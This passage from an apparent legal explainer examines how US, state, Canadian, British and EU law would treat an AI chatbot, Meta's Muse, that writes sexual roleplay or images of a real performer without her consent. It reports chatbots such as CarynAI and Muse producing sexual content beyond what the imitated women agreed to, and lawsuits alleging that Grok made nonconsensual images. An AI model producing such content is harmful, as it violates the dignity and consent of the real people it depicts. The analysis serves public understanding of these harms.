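In 2023, the influencer Caryn Marjorie licensed CarynAI, a chatbot that talked to her fans in her voice. Fans made the conversations sexual, and the chatbot's replies disturbed her. Her experience doesn't prove that consent is worthless, because one could say that she had agreed to an imitation within certain limits and the chatbot exceeded them. In that case, the remedy is a more careful licence, which could list the acts and subjects the chatbot must decline and let her withdraw it altogether. But to know whether the chatbot kept to the limits, she or someone she trusts would have to read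 at least a sample of the conversations, and the fans might object to that as strongly as she objected to the replies.

A better licence would still protect only the person who signed it. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose campaign team, with his consent, orders a clearly labelled fake recording of him insulting a minority to stir up ethnic tension. The minority has grounds to complain about the recording even though he doesn't. Similarly, a twin that never refuses anything could teach a fan to expect the same of women who never licensed one, and the woman who licensed it can't consent for them.

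The person who sells the twin may have little reason to prevent this. CarynAI charged by the minute, and telling a pushy customer to stop is likely to end the call.

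## What the law says about generated images, generated text and the company

American law treats a generated nude of Vanniall very differently from a written sex scene about her, however explicit the writing. If a real fan had the conversation she staged, Muse might send him a realistic nude picture of her, clothed pictures of her with explicit text, or only text. All three cases matter because Cole's account doesn't establish whether Muse's pictures were explicit.

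A real fan's session also makes a better legal example than Vanniall's own. Vanniall typed the requests herself, so Meta could argue that she had authorised whatever Muse sent back.

### The crime of publishing a digital forgery

The main federal statute, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), became law on 19 May 2025. It punishes people who publish certain sexual images and requires platforms to remove them on request. To convict someone over a generated picture of an adult, prosecutors must prove all of the following:

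- The picture is a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person.
- The defendant knowingly published it through an online service.
- She did not consent to its publication.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts "in a public or commercial setting".
- What it depicts is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

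The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from an authentic one. "Intimate" means, roughly, that the image shows nudity or sexually explicit conduct. Text therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does a picture of Vanniall in a convention outfit, whatever Muse writes beneath it. Calling the character "fictional" would be no defence for a nude picture that showed Vanniall's face, because the definition depends on what the picture shows.

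Even with a nude, prosecutors would have trouble proving publication. The Act doesn't define "publish". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis written for members of Congress, suggests that a court could use the ordinary meaning, making something generally known. Sending a picture to one person by email or direct message might then fall outside the Act. One federal court treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing, but under a different section of communications law, and the appeals court upheld the result for other reasons. Courts may also resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. A picture that Muse makes for the man who asked for it seems even less "published" than a direct message. If he posted it on a forum, he would have published it himself.

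Lack of consent should be easier to prove. The Act defines consent as "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", which a person doesn't give simply by working in pornography. Agreeing to the creation of an image also doesn't count as agreeing to its publication.

But a defence lawyer could also use Vanniall's career to argue that she has already exposed her body commercially, so a generated nude depicts nothing she hasn't shown. The better reading is that "what is depicted" means the particular scene, and she has never had sex with a fan on a convention floor. That reading protects her less against a plain nude, which may depict little except a body her subscribers have seen.

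It is also unclear whom prosecutors would charge. The fan requested the picture, but Muse delivered it. According to the Congressional Research Service, "knowingly" typically requires actual awareness of what the material is, though courts sometimes accept wilful blindness instead. If no Meta employee saw the picture, prosecutors would have little evidence of awareness. The Act offers a defence to companies that only provide a connection, but not to those that create the content or control the system involved, so Meta would probably struggle to use it.

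### The 48-hour removal duty

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the person's consent. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces these rules. Its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the civil penalty at up to $53,088 per violation. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that the agency sent Meta a reminder before the deadline.

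The duty works reasonably well for a picture on Instagram. It would rarely help with a picture in a private chat, because a request must contain enough information for the platform to find the picture, and Vanniall normally wouldn't know it existed. The duty also covers only images "published" on the platform, which raises the same difficulty as the criminal offence.

Muse might not count as a covered platform. The Act covers services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, and services that regularly publish or host nonconsensual intimate images as part of their business. Instagram clearly belongs to the first group. Muse is mainly an assistant whose replies come from Meta's own model, although the Act lists messages among user-generated content.

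The FTC has read the definition broadly so far. In May it sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, and told them they appeared to be breaking the Act by offering victims no removal process. According to the FTC's template, the letters are not formal determinations. Those companies are in the business of making such pictures, so the warnings don't show that the agency would treat a general assistant the same way.

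Only the FTC can enforce the removal duty. The Act gives victims no express right to sue, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General. A separate federal law from 2022 lets people sue over intimate images disclosed without their consent, but whether it covers generated images is unsettled.

The duty could also hurt performers. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that nonconsensual imagery is a serious harm but calls the statute "a weapon of mass censorship". A platform risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves a picture up but is immune from claims if it removes a lawful one in good faith, so it has reason to remove pictures when in doubt. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service add that the person who posted a picture has no way to contest a good-faith removal. Someone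 with a grudge against Vanniall could use the procedure against pictures that she made and posted herself.

### Bills on making and copying

The DEFIANCE Act would deal with the publication problem directly. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by 17 November, when CBS News published *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The bill will lapse if the House doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

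The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would let a woman sue anyone who knowingly produced an intimate digital forgery of her without her consent, even if nobody shared it. She would have to show that the producer knew, or recklessly disregarded, both her lack of consent and the likelihood of harm. She could also sue someone who "knowingly solicited and received" the forgery, such as a fan who asks Muse for a nude. She could sue even if the picture were labeled as fake.

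She could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The higher amount might apply if a fan generated pictures of her and then pursued her at a convention. She would have ten years to sue from the date when she reasonably discovered the violation, which helps if the pictures were made in secret.

Suing Meta would be harder than suing the fan. A court would have to decide whether a company "knowingly" produces a picture that its model makes automatically. Muse's refusals might help her, because they show that Meta's system had detected the lack of consent. But a court might well require that a human being knew.

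Performers face another obstacle because the 2022 law that the bill would amend doesn't allow claims over commercial pornography unless someone produced it through force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. The bill would apply the same rule to forgeries. A picture made for one fan in a chat doesn't look like commercial pornography, but a defendant might still argue that it is. The bill also wouldn't cover text or pictures of clothed people.

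The NO FAKES Act would protect a person's voice and appearance whether or not the material is sexual. Legislators reintroduced it in May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to Senator Blackburn's office (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). It went onto the Senate calendar six days later. The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment and cover only later conduct, so it couldn't have applied to the November finding.

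The bill published by the U.S. Congress would give everyone the right to authorise a "digital replica", a highly realistic, computer-generated version of their voice or visual likeness. A clothed picture of Vanniall could therefore qualify. However, the bill imposes liability for making a replica available to the public, which a private chat normally doesn't do. It also protects companies that offer a product capable of making replicas, unless the product is designed or marketed mainly to copy specific people without authorisation, or has little other commercial use. That protection would easily cover a general assistant like Muse.

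The bill would be more useful for licensed AI twins. A licence would have to be in writing, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years while the person is alive. This would make an open-ended licence harder to enforce against a performer.

### State law in New York and California

In New York, where Vanniall works, the criminal law on sharing intimate images expressly covers digitally created ones. The state also lets people sue over the disclosure of sexually explicit deepfakes of them, and California provides a similar right. These laws were written mainly to target people who share images, and they cover only intimate or sexually explicit ones, so clothed pictures and written roleplay fall outside them.

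State publicity rights, which let people control the commercial use of their identity, are more promising for text. New York requires written consent before a business uses a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade. California covers their use in products as well as in advertising. Vanniall could argue that Muse used her name and persona in a product that Meta sells subscriptions to. Meta would reply that it never advertised her, that the user chose her, and that writing about a real person is not a commercial use of her name.

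*No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a California case about a music video game, offers some support for her side. The members of a rock band had licensed their likenesses for the game and objected when players could make their avatars perform other artists' songs. The appeals court let their publicity claim proceed because the avatars were literal recreations of the band doing what it was famous for. Muse's character also did things that the woman it imitated had never agreed to do. But the game reproduced the musicians' bodies, so the precedent applies better to images than to a conversation.

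Defamation law doesn't have the same publication problem, since telling one other person is normally enough. But it requires a false statement that someone could take as fact, and a fan who has asked for a roleplay knows that the events are invented. Vanniall might have a stronger claim if Muse told a user outside the roleplay that she welcomes sexual advances from fans.

State laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support, are meant to protect users. New York's requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to respond when users express suicidal thoughts. California's has similar requirements and extra protections for minors. Even if Muse counts as a companion chatbot, these laws don't protect the women it imitates.

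Minnesota's law against nudification apps regulates the tools themselves. It took effect on 1 August 2026, shortly after xAI, the maker of Grok, sued over it. In September a judge let the state enforce the law while the case continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI, which had said it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines, gave notice that it would appeal. A law of this kind can apply whether or not anyone publishes the image, but it still requires an image.

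| | Realistic nude picture | Clothed picture in a sexual chat | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Only if a private chat counts as publication | Not covered | Not covered |
| DEFIANCE Act, if enacted | Probably covers the user; Meta's liability is uncertain | Not covered | Not covered |
| NO FAKES Act, if enacted | Only if someone makes it available to the public | Only if someone makes it available to the public | Not covered |
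| State laws on sexual deepfakes | Mostly if someone discloses it | Not covered | Not covered |
| State publicity rights | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable, but weaker |

### Section 230 and Meta's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Act, passed in 1996, is why people can rarely sue a social network over what its users post. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The protection doesn't cover content that the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

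On a plain reading, that leaves Meta exposed to liability, because Muse composed the scene. Meta could argue that the user supplied the idea and that the model only recombined what other people had written. That argument might work for a chatbot that quotes a web page, but it is strained for a new scene in which the character escalates every advance. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the protection wouldn't cover AI-generated text, but his remark wasn't a ruling.

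In *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about advertising, a court let claims proceed on the theory that Meta's generative tools can make the company a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the court assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and that its decision doesn't bind other courts. Still, the reasoning would fit Muse at least as well, because an advertiser usually uses Meta's tools to present its own message, whereas the fan gave Muse a premise and let it write the woman's lines.

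The lawsuits over Grok could produce clearer rulings. *Defective by Design* (Baldocchi) describes a complaint that the political influencer Ashley St. Clair filed against xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. A proposed class action followed in California eight days later, alleging that xAI failed to install safeguards against thousands of nonconsensual images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Three Tennessee teenagers have also sued. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) expected their case to test how far Section 230 reaches.

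The known rulings in these cases are procedural. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 30 July a federal judge in California let a group of women suing xAI keep their names secret. That would matter to many potential plaintiffs, though less to a performer who has already complained in public. xAI has tried to move one case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). All these suits concern images, so even a clear defeat for xAI would leave the law on generated text uncertain.

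Without Section 230 as a defence, Meta would be liable only if Vanniall could show that it had broken a law. For a conversation without pictures, the lack of a suitable claim is probably a bigger problem for her than Section 230.

### The free-speech defence

The best-known ruling on chatbot text came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, which she filed after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Because the case concerned harm to a user, it does little to clarify what a company owes someone its chatbot imitates.

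Laws against sharing real intimate images have survived similar challenges in the highest courts of six states, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of those courts applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The laws they upheld were narrow and covered private pictures of identifiable people. However, Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that a federal judge ruled against California's law on election deepfakes, which challengers said chilled political speech and conflicted with Section 230.

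A ban on sexual text about real people would face the hardest legal challenge. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a magazine's crude sexual parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, partly because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. A user could argue the same about a roleplay. But Muse's scene wasn't satire and made no comment on Vanniall, so a court could treat it differently. The Court has also protected the right to possess obscene material at home since *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). That case would help the user more than Meta, which supplies the material from its own servers.

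Legislators could reduce the constitutional risk by regulating the commercial service and leaving private writing alone. For example, a law might forbid companies to generate explicit roleplay as an identifiable living person without that person's permission, with exceptions for satire and memoir. Such a law would still restrict speech based on its content, and it is uncertain whether courts would uphold it.

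### Canada, Britain and the European Union

Canadian law also focuses on distribution. British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act, for example, covers digitally altered images but is aimed at people who distribute them or threaten to. Britain goes further and makes it an offence to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. A fan in London who asked for a realistic nude could therefore commit a crime without showing it to anyone. The European Union is banning nudification apps from December 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). These measures also concern images, so they would not apply to a text-only roleplay.

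### Investigations of Meta

No authority is publicly known to have acted on the roleplay finding. Two official inquiries from November concern other subjects.

Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading a multistate investigation of Muse over privacy. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026) reports concerns that Muse reads emails and texts without permission, builds profiles of users' friends and family, and exposes private details through shared chat links. Knudsen's office has demanded records on these practices and on age checks, and Meta has 30 days to respond. The records on profiles of people who don't use Muse are the most relevant to Vanniall's complaint, because they might show how Muse gathers material about a named person. The reported demand doesn't mention sexual conversation or impersonation.

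On 18 November, six days after Cole's story, a group of senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about advertisements for nudify apps. The letter, published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), cites researchers who linked more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms to one network of apps. Meta had counted about 3,000. The senators asked for answers by 9 December. They did not mention Muse, but they asked Meta to help them examine "potential gaps in federal law", since the Take It Down Act has not stopped companies from advertising nudify tools.

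The FTC could investigate Muse under its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which the Take It Down Act leaves intact. A deception case would need a promise that Meta had broken, and Muse's terms contain no promise about what it will write. For an unfairness case, the FTC would have to show substantial injury that people couldn't reasonably avoid. Vanniall can't avoid a conversation she doesn't know about, but the FTC would still need evidence of how often such conversations happen and what harm they cause.
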